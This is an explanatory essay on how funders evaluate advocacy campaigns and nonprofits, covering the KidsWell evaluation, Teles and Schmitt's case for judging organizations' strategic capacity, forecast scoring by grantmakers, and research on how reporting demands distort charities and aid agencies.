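### A campaign for children's health insurance

The Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation, spent nearly $29 million between 2011 and 2016 on KidsWell, a campaign to get more American children health insurance. The money went to advocacy groups in seven states and to ten national organizations that supported them. For *Aiming High*, Dunleavy Hoag, Lipson and Peebles (2016) surveyed 29 representatives of the state groups and 10 representatives of the national organizations. They also compared when the groups campaigned with when policies changed, month by month, and interviewed 40 legislators, agency heads and governors' advisers about how much the groups had influenced policy in their states.

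| State | Policy | Big influence | Moderate | Small | None | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Expanding Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Florida | Ending a five-year wait for immigrant children | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maryland | Design of the state's insurance marketplace | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mississippi | None adopted (leaders rated influence on the Medicaid debate) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
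| New Mexico | Expanding Medicaid | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| New York | A new plan for people on low incomes | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Texas | Averting cuts to Medicaid | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Outside Mississippi, 22 of the 34 leaders saw a big or moderate influence, but these ratings are weaker evidence of what the funding achieved than they seem. California's leaders agreed that the state would probably have expanded Medicaid without the groups, mainly for budget reasons, yet two of them still called the groups' influence moderate. Some leaders in New York also thought many of the reforms would have happened anyway, though the groups had sped them up or improved them. People who rate "influence" evidently rate contribution, so an evaluator should ask separately what would have happened without the group, and when.

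Dunleavy Hoag and colleagues treated timing as supporting evidence only, because advocates in one state told them that most policies there take two years to adopt. They also didn't credit KidsWell with the fall in uninsured children, since the 2010 federal health reform and many other factors were affecting coverage. Between 2009 and 2014, the uninsured rate among children fell from 7.8% to 4.7% in the four states that expanded Medicaid and from 15.4% to 10.1% in the three that didn't. One of those three was Mississippi, where the groups won nothing.

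Other evaluators have asked more precise questions about a single policy. *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* (Kane and Levine, 2018) describes three questions about a coalition for foreign-aid reform and President Obama's 2010 directive on global development: whether the coalition helped get the directive issued, whether it shaped the content, and whether it contributed to the changes that followed. A group could easily do one of these without the others. In *Using Contribution Analysis to Explore Potential Causal Linkages*, Kane, Levine and colleagues describe building a timeline of an advocacy group's meetings, briefs and media work and comparing it with when the policy shifted. According to BetterEvaluation, they published an article in 2021 that applies contribution analysis to two advocacy cases.

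The coalition's own summary of its evaluation, *MFAN Evaluation Finds Focused, Effective Coalition Shaping Foreign Assistance Policy* (Ingran, San Martin and Veillette, 2017), reports that members achieved more together than they would have individually. The evidence for this counterfactual claim comes from surveys and interviews, which support it only weakly.

### Whether attention and access predict new laws

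Most of these techniques measure *interim outcomes*, the changes that come before a new policy, such as press attention, access to officials and co-sponsors for a bill. Funders want these measures because they can't wait 20 years for the policy itself. But interim outcomes are useful as forecasts only if campaigns that achieve them win more often than those that don't, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen wrote in 2012 that one of the field's biggest challenges was still to find out whether cultivating champions is worthwhile and whether a group's capacity for advocacy predicts later wins.

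In individual cases, interim progress can be only loosely connected to policy change. The US Senate passed an immigration bill in May 2006, soon after the demonstrations, but it never became law. Tennessee's Senate voted 21 to 10 in 2014 for a bill to help poor children pay for private schools, but the bill failed when its House sponsor withdrew it from a committee. In the KidsWell evaluation, leaders in Mississippi rated at least one group as moderately or very effective at every kind of advocacy they were asked about, but the groups won nothing. New Mexico's groups had no strong relationship with the state's Medicaid agency, and the state expanded Medicaid anyway. Leaders there mainly credited the governor and the economy.

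Interim outcomes may still be useful despite these cases, because a good predictor can be wrong most of the time. If 4% of all bills pass and 20% of bills with many co-sponsors do, then bills with many co-sponsors pass five times as often as bills overall, even though four out of five of them fail. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that recruiting co-sponsors helps a bill pass, since legislators like to join a bill that is going to pass. In the hospital case, the scandal could have produced both the co-sponsors and the law.

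To find out, evaluators would need ratings recorded before the votes in many campaigns, including losing ones. Until then, interim outcomes are most useful for identifying campaigns that are making no progress. A group that can't get a meeting with anyone on the committee after three years is probably not influencing it.

### Exaggeration, silence and missing failures

Groups overstate their own role, and competition for credit makes this worse. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen warn that if only one group in a coalition can get credit for a win, every group will claim it, so they advise funders not to insist on proof of attribution. *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* (Hopkins, 2021) draws on five advocacy evaluations. Like the World Bank's evaluators, Hopkins recommends working back from the outcome to the group's part in it. She also suggests that team members take turns as "bias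 detector" and challenge their colleagues' conclusions.

Whitehurst and colleagues asked legislators and political insiders in three states to rate the influence of several education groups on a scale from 1 to 7, and included a group that didn't exist. The invented group scored 2.26 on average, so a score of 2.5 for a real group is little evidence of influence. The real groups scored significantly higher. But only 30% to 37% of people replied in each state, and they generally rated the winning side as more influential. Comparing scores with those of an invented group can't show whether the winners really were more influential or whether people inferred influence from the result.

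Officials may hide an advocate's influence to look independent, or exaggerate it to please a group they will need later. Levine, replying to a reader of the post by Kane and colleagues, recalls a policymaker who denied knowing about a children's march because it wasn't in his interest to admit its influence on him. She recommends working out why an official would say such a thing and checking it against other sources. In another case, the evaluators couldn't reach the policymaker and their other sources conflicted, so they said they could not draw a firm conclusion.

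This remedy can itself introduce bias. If an evaluator explains away officials' denials but believes their thanks, nothing an official says will count against the group, so she has to discount both. Levine also takes care that published findings don't harm future advocacy, which is considerate but may give readers a gentler account than the evidence supports.

Evaluators seldom study failures. Hopkins says contribution analysis starts from an outcome that advocates or others have already achieved, which leaves out most lost campaigns, although she allows that the outcome could be an absence of change. In a 2011 exchange in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt complained that most new tools cover mainly positive outcomes and neglect the forces trying to prevent them. They would rather evaluate the organization than its campaigns. The best remedy is to choose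 campaigns before anyone knows how they will end. Whitehurst and colleagues did this in Tennessee, where they interviewed advocates while a bill was pending and again after it died.

Work that prevents a bad law is harder still to evaluate, because there is no law to examine. Texas at least had a written proposal to cut the fees that Medicaid pays to doctors and other providers by 10%. A bill that nobody introduces because its sponsor expects a fight may leave no trace. Evaluators can partly solve this by recording threats as they arise and asking outsiders how likely each one is to become law. Bellwethers already give such forecasts for policies that advocates want. If they gave each of ten harmful bills a 60% chance and only two passed, four fewer than expected, the evaluator could look for what stopped the others. She would also need forecasts for bills that nobody fought, to check whether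 the bellwethers overestimate the chance that harmful bills pass.

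## Judging advocacy groups by their skill instead of their results

A funder who can't tell whether a campaign changed a law could judge the people who ran it instead. Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, a former foundation official and Senate aide, proposed this in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011). They want funders to evaluate advocacy organizations instead of individual acts of advocacy, relying on the judgment of someone who knows the politics well.

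### Why a campaign's result is a poor guide

They argue that politics is nonlinear, meaning that results don't rise steadily with effort. A cause can make no progress for decades and then win suddenly. Years of quiet persuasion and lawsuits preceded the 2010 repeal of "don't ask, don't tell", which had kept openly gay Americans out of the military. An interim win may be a fluke, or even set the cause back by rousing the opposition or convincing politicians that they have dealt with the problem.

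Tactics also stop working once opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls signaled mass support until everyone started doing it. Public interest lawsuits were powerful in the 1970s but became less so as their targets organized and learned to fight back. A list of best practices drawn from past wins will go out of date and may lead funders to reject new approaches. MoveOn.org, founded in 1998, faced years of skepticism because it asked its members for many small actions instead of following the usual membership model.

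Finally, no group wins alone. Researchers at Dartmouth College who studied medical costs contributed to US health reform, as did political organizers who weren't working on health at all. Some groups' work also mainly benefits other groups. An organization that trains young advocates and keeps losing them to more prominent employers may seem to have a staffing problem, even though its training helps the movement.

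These are good reasons to distrust a campaign's result as a measure of its quality. But they support judging the organization's skill instead only if an evaluator can recognize a capable organization without looking at its results.

### Health reform and cap-and-trade

Teles and Schmitt's main example compares two American campaigns, one for health reform and one for climate legislation. Health reformers spent hundreds of millions of dollars, worked out the basic policy in advance, and negotiated for years with groups that could have blocked it, such as small business. By 2007 funders had set aside tens of millions for grassroots work aimed at key legislators. Climate campaigners worked for more than a decade on a cap-and-trade law, which would have limited total emissions and let companies trade permits. They had agreed on a single policy and had the support of many large businesses and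 a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film. Congress passed health reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been "mainly a function of dumb luck".

The political scientist Theda Skocpol compared the same two campaigns in *Naming the Problem* (2013). According to Grist, she gave much of the credit for the health care bill's passage to Health Care for America Now, a network of grassroots groups in all 50 states that kept pressing legislators after setbacks. The main climate coalition concentrated on deal-making in Congress and, as Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) reports, expected its business partners to deliver Republican votes. But *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, also in Grist, argues that if the recession had come at another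 time, the climate bill would have passed and everyone would be praising the coalition's strategy.

Two campaigns are too few to show whether Skocpol's explanation is right, because they differed in their opponents and subject as well as in their grassroots support. But her explanation also predicts that campaigns without grassroots pressure will lose more often on other bills, which researchers could check.

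### Signs of strategic capacity

Teles and Schmitt want funders to look for *strategic capacity*, an organization's ability to understand its political surroundings and adapt to them. They expect a group with this ability to attract and motivate talented people, gather intelligence about its opponents, coordinate its work and have a coherent culture. They also look for a record of reorganizing when its tactics fail.

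The organizer and scholar Marshall Ganz had earlier used a similar idea to explain how California's farm workers built a successful union. In *Why David Sometimes Wins* (2009), he credits the leaders' motivation, the diversity of their ties and knowledge, and their creative way of making decisions. Ganz started from a famous success and asked what produced it, so he can't show how many failed unions had the same qualities.

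Advocacy groups can also lose capacity. According to a biography on Marshall Ganz's website, the union lost it after 1977, when its president, Cesar Chavez, purged long-serving leaders and began to prize loyalty above all. Membership later fell from a peak of 60,000 to around 5,000. Ganz was one of the leaders who resigned, so the account isn't neutral. A funder who had judged the union in 1976 would have needed to judge it again a few years later.

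The greatest danger is that evaluators will infer strategic capacity from a win. Suppose one group in ten is exceptionally skilled, and skill doubles a group's chance of winning a campaign from 5% to 10%. Of every 1,000 groups, 10 skilled ones and 45 ordinary ones will win, so only 18% of the winners are skilled. Yet any of the 55 could give a convincing account of how it adapted.

Teles and Schmitt themselves make the mistake of judging by results. They praise conservative foundations whose staff read their grantees' work instead of demanding reports, and say that real-world politics has "vindicated" this approach many times over. If luck can decide the fate of a climate bill, it could also explain those foundations' victories.

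Evaluators could test the proposal by rating many groups for strategic capacity now, sealing the ratings, and checking years later whether the highly rated groups won more often. Without such a test, nobody knows whether the signs on the list predict which groups will win.

### Spread betting

Teles and Schmitt recommend *spread betting* because nobody can tell in advance which strategy will succeed. The funder backs many organizations, strategies and issues, accepts that most will fail, and judges the whole portfolio over as long a period as possible. In *how to evaluate advocacy*, Peter Levine infers that funders shouldn't try to build one unified coalition. He also cites research by Jeffrey Berry and colleagues in which money explained only about 5% of the variation in lobbying outcomes, so a funder can't count on winning by putting everything into the biggest campaign.

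Suppose a funder makes twenty grants, each with an independent 5% chance of winning a new law. She should expect one win on average, but the chance of no wins at all is

**0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36**

If a program officer makes 20 grants, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of no wins is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A foundation that fires every program officer who has no wins will therefore lose some good ones.

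The record also provides little evidence about the officer's skill. In the table, an ordinary officer picks grants with a 5% chance of success, and a skilled one picks grants with a 10% chance. The last column is based on even prior odds that she is skilled.

| Wins in 20 grants | Probability if she is ordinary | Probability if she is skilled | Likelihood ratio for skill | Probability that she is skilled |
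|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 3.2 | 76% |

An officer with two wins has twice as many as an ordinary officer should expect, but the odds that she is skilled are only 3 to 2. If a foundation employed one skilled officer and one ordinary one, the ordinary officer would win more laws 17% of the time and tie 21% of the time. The foundation would need between 150 and 200 grants from each officer to have an 80% chance of recognizing the skilled one, with a 5% risk of mistaking an ordinary officer for a skilled one.

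These figures assume that the grants succeed or fail independently. Suppose all twenty need the same political opening, which has a 50% chance of occurring, and each grant has a 10% chance of success if it does. Each grant's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance of no wins rises from 36% to 56%. Spreading grants over different issues and levels of government, as Teles and Schmitt advise, reduces this risk.

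A funder judging a whole portfolio must still estimate what would have happened without its grants. Teles and Schmitt hope that funders can estimate what investors call "alpha", the return above the average. Investors can look up the market's average, but nobody publishes one for advocacy. A funder who backs twenty bills that already have an even chance of passing can expect about ten to pass even if its money changes nothing.

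### Reputation and the intelligence analyst

An evaluator can also ask people in the field whom they trust and listen to. Teles and Schmitt consider this probably the most important kind of knowledge and the hardest to get. Leaders may be too harsh on groups that compete with theirs for money and too generous to groups run by friends. They may also be frank only with people they have known for years, which rules out most consultants. Network mapping can identify well-connected groups, but Teles and Schmitt think it takes judgment to tell which ones have influence.

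The biases of friends and rivals may not cancel out. A group rated by five friends and one rival will get a better average than an equally good group rated by one friend and five rivals. Reputation may also partly reflect results, as in Whitehurst and colleagues' survey of education insiders. Questions about behavior would be safer, such as whose analysis a legislative aide last used and for what.

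Teles and Schmitt compare the ideal evaluator to a foreign intelligence analyst, who combines official statistics she knows to be incomplete with the accounts of insiders, some of whom are lying. Teles and Schmitt trust the evaluator's experience more than any formula.

Some analysts are very accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that one intelligence unit had made over about six years, such as whether a country would start a war within six months. In 94% of cases, the analysts had given a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and the analysts were generally underconfident.

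But those analysts had attached a number to each forecast, and experts later tracked what happened. This is much closer to scorekeeping than to the tacit judgment Teles and Schmitt recommend, and Mandel and Barnes note that intelligence organizations seldom keep score this way. The analysts were also predicting events, usually no more than about a year ahead, whereas an advocacy evaluator has to judge who caused an event and may never find out whether she was right.

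This makes a grantmaker's intuition hard to train. *Assessing Advocacy*, by Nathan Huttner, Jason Blau and Ivan Barkhorn of the consultancy Redstone Strategy Group, cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts develop reliable intuition only where events are regular enough to predict and they can practice for a long time. If politics is as chaotic as Teles and Schmitt believe, it is a poor place to develop that intuition. Teles and Schmitt could answer that organizations are more regular than politics, and that an experienced grantmaker soon learns to recognize which ones hire well. That is plausible, but she still needs evidence that groups that hire well win more.

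Tacit judgment is hard to pass on. When a grantmaker leaves, she takes her contacts, and her successor can't work out why she trusted one group and not another. Teles and Schmitt recommend keeping the same staff for a long time. A foundation could also have two people rate the same groups separately, since wide disagreement would show that at least one of them was wrong.

### Replies from evaluators

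Professional evaluators answered that their methods already allowed for messy politics. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review exchange, David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute conceded that evaluators can rarely say precisely who caused a change, but said they can help advocates state their assumptions and find out which were wrong. Lisa Ranghelli of the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy added that her organization was already assessing sets of groups over five years. Teles and Schmitt replied that one popular template offered 43 activities and outcomes, so its users were relying on judgment while appearing rigorous. They are right that someone has to choose, but others can at least criticize choices that are written down, as in an explicit theory of change.

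Redstone proposed scoring a campaign from 1 to 5 on nine conditions, such as a feasible solution and a powerful champion inside government. The funder averages the scores within three stages (getting on the agenda, adoption and implementation) to estimate the chance of completing each stage, then multiplies the three chances. The funder does this with and without the campaign, and the difference is the campaign's estimated contribution. For a campaign to limit oil shale leasing on public land in the western United States, the estimated chance of success rose from about one in five to one in two.

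Multiplying the scores for the stages makes sense, because a law that nobody carries out is worth little. Averaging the scores within a stage makes less sense. Adoption has five conditions, and a campaign that scores 5 on four of them and 1 on having a champion averages 4.2, even though the bill may have no chance without a champion. The authors also estimate that advocates contributed around 60 percentage points to a 2009 law protecting the Wyoming Range from drilling. They got that figure by applying their own framework after the law had passed, so it doesn't test the framework.

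The Walton Family Foundation disagreed with Teles and Schmitt, who had named it as a funder that used their approach. Marc Holley, Matthew Carr and Mindy Hightower King argued on the foundation's behalf in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that logic models and verifiable measures suit advocacy just as well as services. The foundation had funded the New Teacher Project, which published reports on how schools evaluate and keep teachers, and had measured the project's success by press coverage and downloads. The three writers called a citation of one report in a speech by Arne Duncan, the US education secretary, "clear and objective evidence" of impact.

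The citation shows that the report reached Duncan. As with the head of state who cited the World Bank, it doesn't show that the report changed his mind. Downloads are even weaker evidence. When the consultancy Firetail interviewed Teles and Schmitt in 2023 for *A shield not a sword*, Teles gave downloads as an example of a "vanity metric".

In that interview Teles described the article as more of a shield than a sword, for advocates to use against funders' unreasonable demands. He said he was "not a complete measurement nihilist" and approved of groups measuring their work to improve it, but he feared that such measurement turns into auditing once a donor sees it. Schmitt thought the field had absorbed much of their argument, and advised evaluators to study what they don't know instead of justifying what they already believe.

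Teles also compared politics to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and a spin every day. Advocates have to supply the bullet through their preparation, but mostly chance decides when it fires. Taken literally, this means a group that stays ready would wait about 55 years on average and have a one in six chance of winning within a decade. Teles concluded that nobody can evaluate the preparation. An evaluator cannot judge it from the result, but can check whether a group has a draft bill and a willing sponsor ready.

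### Scoring a grantmaker's forecasts

Grantmakers can test their own judgment by writing down forecasts and scoring them later. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, began recording numerical forecasts in 2016. By March 2022, its staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false (Prieto 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*).

The predictions were well calibrated overall, meaning events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. Predictions made with over 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of these. Staff were much worse at telling which events would happen. Their average *Brier score*, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.217, where a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The intelligence analysts scored 0.074,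 but on different questions that may have been easier.

Even this modest result may overstate the grantmakers' accuracy, since they usually scored their own predictions and had left 487 overdue ones unscored. Some forecasts were about events partly under their control, such as whether they would want to renew the grant. But they made most forecasts in minutes or even seconds, so they might do better with more effort.

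*Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) found a similar pattern in 198 resolved forecasts by staff at GiveWell, which mainly funds global health work. Staff slightly overestimated the chances of events they thought likely and slightly underestimated the chances of events they thought unlikely. They were also too optimistic about how quickly work would get done. For a set of forecasts in March 2025, GiveWell (2025) also consulted 11 outside experts and 25 professional forecasters, whose views it can compare with those of its staff.

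A foundation can get feedback from forecasts much sooner than from new laws, because it can attach half a dozen predictions to one grant. But a grantmaker gains little by predicting only whether each campaign will win. Someone who gives a 5% chance to campaigns that actually have a 10% chance will have a Brier score only 0.0025 worse, on average, than someone who says 10%, and detecting such a small gap takes a great many forecasts. Predictions about hiring or meetings resolve faster, but being good at them may not mean being good at picking winning campaigns. Old forecasts about distant victories are also hard to learn from. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that forecasts looking ten or more years ahead were often too vague to score.

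Forecasts of what a grant will *add* are harder still to check. If a grantmaker writes that her money will raise a bill's chance of passing from 40% to 60%, she can compare only the 60% with what happens. She can partly check the 40% by making the same kind of forecast for campaigns she turns down. If she gave those bills a 40% chance without her money and 60% of them pass, she has probably been overestimating what her grants add.

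## How demands for measurable results change what nonprofits do

When Teles expressed the fear that donors turn measurement into auditing, researchers had already been studying this problem in charities and aid agencies for about twenty years.

### Accountability myopia

In *Accountability myopia*, Alnoor Ebrahim (2005) challenged the assumption that more accountability is always better. He described two kinds of short-sightedness about nonprofits that provide services. One is looking at each of an organization's relationships separately instead of considering all its obligations together. The other is treating accountability as following rules in the short term, and losing sight of the long-term social change it is supposed to serve.

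The hospital group could run into both problems. If it has five funders and each wants a yearly report that takes three weeks to write, the reports take fifteen weeks, nearly a third of one person's working year. Each request is modest, and no funder sees the total. If the next grant depends on the report, the staff also have a reason to leave out the briefing that nobody read. The funder then thinks the work went better than it did, and the group loses the record it would need to write a better briefing. Ebrahim wants a broader idea of accountability that includes learning from such failures.

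*Accountability in practice* (Ebrahim, 2003) observes that charities answer mainly "upward", to donors, and much less to the people they serve or to their own mission. Ebrahim's book *NGOs and Organizational Change* follows two charities in rural western India and their foreign funders, and argues that reporting systems shaped how staff thought about their work as well as what they did. *How does accountability affect mission?* (Christensen and Ebrahim, 2006) studies an American nonprofit for immigrants and refugees and finds that donors' requirements did not necessarily help it achieve its mission. The nonprofit's staff coped partly by tying evaluation closely to their daily tasks.

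These studies explain well how reporting can crowd out learning, but they cover very few organizations and can't show how often this happens or how much harm it does.

### When outputs are enough

Funders often want evidence as far along the chain of results as possible. Ebrahim and Rangan (2014) argue in *What Impact?* that this is a mistake for many organizations. A relief agency should answer for its *outputs*, such as how many tents it delivered and how quickly. Whether survivors later rebuild their livelihoods depends on much that the agency doesn't control, and helping them do so may not be its job.

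They think an organization can measure longer-term outcomes in two situations. The first is when it does something narrow whose effect is already well established. Aravind Eye Hospital in India, for example, performed over 340,000 operations in 2012, most of them for cataracts. It checks whether patients can see, but doesn't try to show that better sight reduces poverty. The second is when an organization controls many linked services, like the Harlem Children's Zone, which works with children from before birth until college in an area of nearly 100 city blocks.

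The Harlem example is weaker than the Indian one because it compares different children in different schools. In 1998, 20% of the area's elementary pupils could read at grade level. In 2011, 48% to 67% of sixth graders in the organization's two main charter schools were at or above grade level in English. Controlling more of a child's surroundings also doesn't show how that child would have done otherwise.

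The argument for measuring outputs also depends on somebody else having tested whether those outputs lead to the next result. In *Making social change efforts more effective* (2019), Ebrahim gives the example of an ambulance service, which should be accountable for arriving quickly and providing good care on the way. This is reasonable because doctors know that speed matters in a cardiac emergency. Nobody has comparable evidence about briefings, so a funder who counts them learns only that the group has been active. Ebrahim and Rangan are right that a four-person group shouldn't have to prove it made hospitals safer, but someone still has to find out whether briefings change bills. A funder with many grantees is better placed to pay for that research than any one of them.

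### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed how rewarding results on an accurate measure can make performance worse. Suppose an employer wants a worker to do two tasks, can measure only one, and pays a bonus for that one. If effort on one task leaves less for the other, the bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured task. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity.

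A simplified version of the hospital case shows the size of the problem. The group has 40 hours a week to divide between meeting legislators, which its funder counts, and finding out what is holding up the bill, which nobody counts. A meeting is useful only if the group knows what to offer, so we treat its progress as the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. The staff divide their time in proportion to how much each task matters to them. Both tasks matter equally to them at first, but then the funder makes renewal depend on the number of meetings.

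| How much meetings matter, compared with finding out | Hours on meetings | Hours on finding out | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Twice as much | 26.7 | 13.3 | 356 |
| Four times as much | 32 | 8 | 256 |

In the last row, the group spends 60% more time in meetings and makes 36% less progress. The funder sees only the meetings and concludes that the target worked.

The target would have helped if the staff had not been working hard. Suppose that without it they would have worked only 20 hours, ten on each task, and made 100 units of progress. If the target got them to work all 40 hours, progress would rise to 256, even with the lopsided split of 32 and 8. The same target therefore harms a group that already works hard and helps one that doesn't, and a distant funder may not know which kind it is funding.

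In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case, the unmeasured task is essential, and workers care how hard they work but not which task they do. If they are offered any bonus for the measured task, they put all their effort into it, so the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, however good the measure is. This works only if people will do a reasonable amount without a bonus, which is plausible for staff who joined a group because they believe in its cause. For a nonprofit, the nearest equivalent to a fixed wage is a multiyear unrestricted grant, which it can spend as it sees fit.

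### Aid agencies under tight and loose control

The largest body of evidence comes from government aid agencies. Honig's article *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (2018), which overlaps with his book *Navigation by Judgment*, examined over 9,000 projects that nine agencies carried out in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. Honig converted the agencies' own project ratings to a six-point scale. He then scored each agency's autonomy by how politically secure it was and how readily it gave up control, and tested whether autonomy mattered more in unstable countries.

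All the agencies did worse in less stable countries, but the drop was smaller for the more autonomous ones. Honig compared predicted ratings in a country as stable as Armenia and one as fragile as Nigeria. The rating was over half a point lower in the fragile country for an agency with the lowest autonomy in his data, but only about 0.06 points lower for one with the highest. He attributes the difference to tight control, which stops staff on the spot from acting on things they know but their managers can't verify, such as that a friendly minister is about to lose his job.

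The pattern held when Honig compared projects within the same sector or country, and when he accounted for whether project staff or independent evaluators gave the rating. But each agency grades on its own scale, so the figures can't show that autonomous agencies did better overall. And with only nine agencies, anything else the autonomous ones had in common, such as hiring better people, could explain the difference. IGC's *Choices, choices*, a blog post about the book, points out that Honig's proposal assumes that staff are motivated, and recommends better hiring.

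Honig also compared two projects to improve local government in South Africa in the mid-2000s. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the main American aid agency, sent trainers to hold sessions of up to a day and counted who attended. DFID placed advisers in municipalities for two or three years and let them set the goals they reported against. Honig found very little evidence that the American training worked, and one of the people delivering it said the team clearly sensed it was failing. The British project changed some municipal practices, though it was no great success either. The comparison only suggests that reporting mattered, because an adviser who stays for two years might well achieve more than a visiting trainer under any reporting system. Honig would reply that USAID chose the visits because they were easy to count.

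Natsios (2010), who had run USAID under President George W. Bush, describes the burden of oversight in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*. He uses "counter-bureaucracy" for the auditors, budget officials and congressional committees that oversee other agencies. One type of budget review took up about two months of field staff's work a year. A former head of USAID's Philippines office told him that reporting and budgeting dominated almost eight months of every year.

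Natsios believes the programs easiest to measure do the least to transform a country, and that the demand for numbers moved money toward them. Health's share of the American foreign aid budget rose from about 6% in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. Scholarships for officials and civic leaders from poor countries, which USAID staff considered their most successful program, fell from at least 17,000 a year in the 1980s to fewer than 1,000.

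Demands for measurable results are only one possible explanation for the growth in health spending. Natsios himself mentions that health programs are popular and that nobody lobbies for disease. In 2003, Bush also asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS. The shift was not clearly a mistake, since Natsios credits the health programs with saving many lives. But the AIDS program's numbers could still be misleading, because it counted each person who walked into a clinic for drugs, including many who never came back for further treatment.

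His best evidence that overseers looked for results too soon is a study he commissioned of USAID's spending on democracy and governance from 1985 to 2005. It found that the spending had a positive effect on democracy, part of which appeared only years later. Researchers could measure the results of this work, but not in time for an annual report.

Even Natsios, who is defending his old agency against its critics, calls financial audits and fraud investigations essential. NYU DRI's *The Wellington Dilemma* (2010), a post from a research institute at New York University, adds that the reporting might have been worthwhile if it had prevented waste or tested whether aid helped anyone. Millions of dollars were still lost in Iraq and Afghanistan, although the overseers' own reports revealed the losses.

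### What happens in nonprofits

Nonprofits depend on grants much as USAID depends on Congress. Gent, Crescenzi and colleagues argue in *The Reputation Trap of NGO Accountability* that when funding cycles are short, a charity's urgent need to show what it achieved may interfere with its long-term goals. Donors then mistake the resulting behavior for incompetence. *If you don't count you don't count*, a study based on interviews and observation, found that heavier monitoring demands significantly affected how several South African charities operated.

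Practitioners in India describe a similar problem. IDR's *It's time to rethink MEL* argues that monitoring, evaluation and learning there now serves mainly as a reporting tool. An article from Tata Trusts, an Indian philanthropy, says that efforts to build evaluation skills falter when people see evaluation as a way for donors to hold them to account.

Other findings are more favorable to measurement. HistPhil (2023), a site about the history of philanthropy, recalls critics' fears that outside ratings would make nonprofits drift from their missions and become more alike. In *Organizational supererogation and the transformation of nonprofit accountability*, Horvath followed 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area from 2002 to 2016. The nonprofits resented compulsory reporting, but he describes how organizations come to do more than their overseers demand. Organizations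 may do this because they find the work useful or because they want to look good.

ERNOP (2023), a European network of philanthropy researchers, summarizes a study of international charities that links monitoring, evaluation and learning with better *perceived* effectiveness. But an organization that collects a lot of evidence about itself may just become more confident in its work. In *Shifting Mindsets*, Holley and Parkhurst (2019) argue that well-designed accountability systems can help foundations learn.

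Leaving an organization alone also has risks. According to Honig, field staff may pursue their own interests, get too close to the people they work with, or honestly misjudge what is needed. The managers of the Bangladesh nutrition project meant well but didn't see what was wrong with it until evaluators checked. But measurement doesn't guarantee that anyone will end work that is failing, and the South African training continued partly because it was meeting its targets.

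Multiyear unrestricted grants are meant to give nonprofits room to learn and adapt. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, an American research organization, surveyed nonprofits that had received large unrestricted gifts from the billionaire MacKenzie Scott and found them mostly enthusiastic. But recipients have little reason to criticize a gift without conditions, and Scott's advisers had picked organizations they thought were well led. Such gifts also tend to be larger than ordinary grants, so any benefit could come from the extra money rather than the lack of restrictions.

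A big foundation has enough grantees to separate these with a randomized trial. It could give 200 groups the same funding over the same five years and randomly choose half to report against yearly targets. Outside judges who didn't know which groups had targets could then assess the work. Their judgments would be imperfect, but the foundation would at least learn whether targets made groups change direction less often or hide more failures.

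### Theories of change as paperwork

Theory-based methods could ease the pressure on a group whose goal is twenty years away, because its funder can look for evidence on the early links in the causal chain instead of demanding a law by the end of the grant. A detailed theory also helps the funder notice work that a count of meetings would miss. If, according to the theory, a committee is stuck on a definition, the funder can see why someone spent a month finding that out.

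Funders have turned tools like the theory of change into required paperwork before. In 1969 USAID introduced the *logical framework*, which requires every project document to list activities, outputs, purposes and goals. According to Natsios, 35 other Western aid agencies adopted it within a few years. Ebrahim notes in *Measuring Social Change* that funders now often require logic models and similar charts. A theory of change with five steps and three assumptions for each gives a nervous funder twenty things to set targets for, and each target can draw effort away from work that isn't on the list. Different funders may also want different theories from the same nonprofit.

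A theory written into a grant agreement can also tie the group to an outdated plan. Suppose the hospital group has promised forty meetings, but then the newspaper scandal breaks and the committee wants a draft bill within a week. The group should cancel its meetings and write the draft, but it may hesitate if its grant renewal depends on the meetings.

Evaluators need a theory written down in advance, because otherwise a nonprofit can fit one to whatever happened. The nonprofit can still change its plan if it dates each change and briefly records the reason and what would count against the new version. An evaluator can then test each version against what happened while it was in use. The funder has to treat the theory as a set of guesses to check rather than a list of promises.

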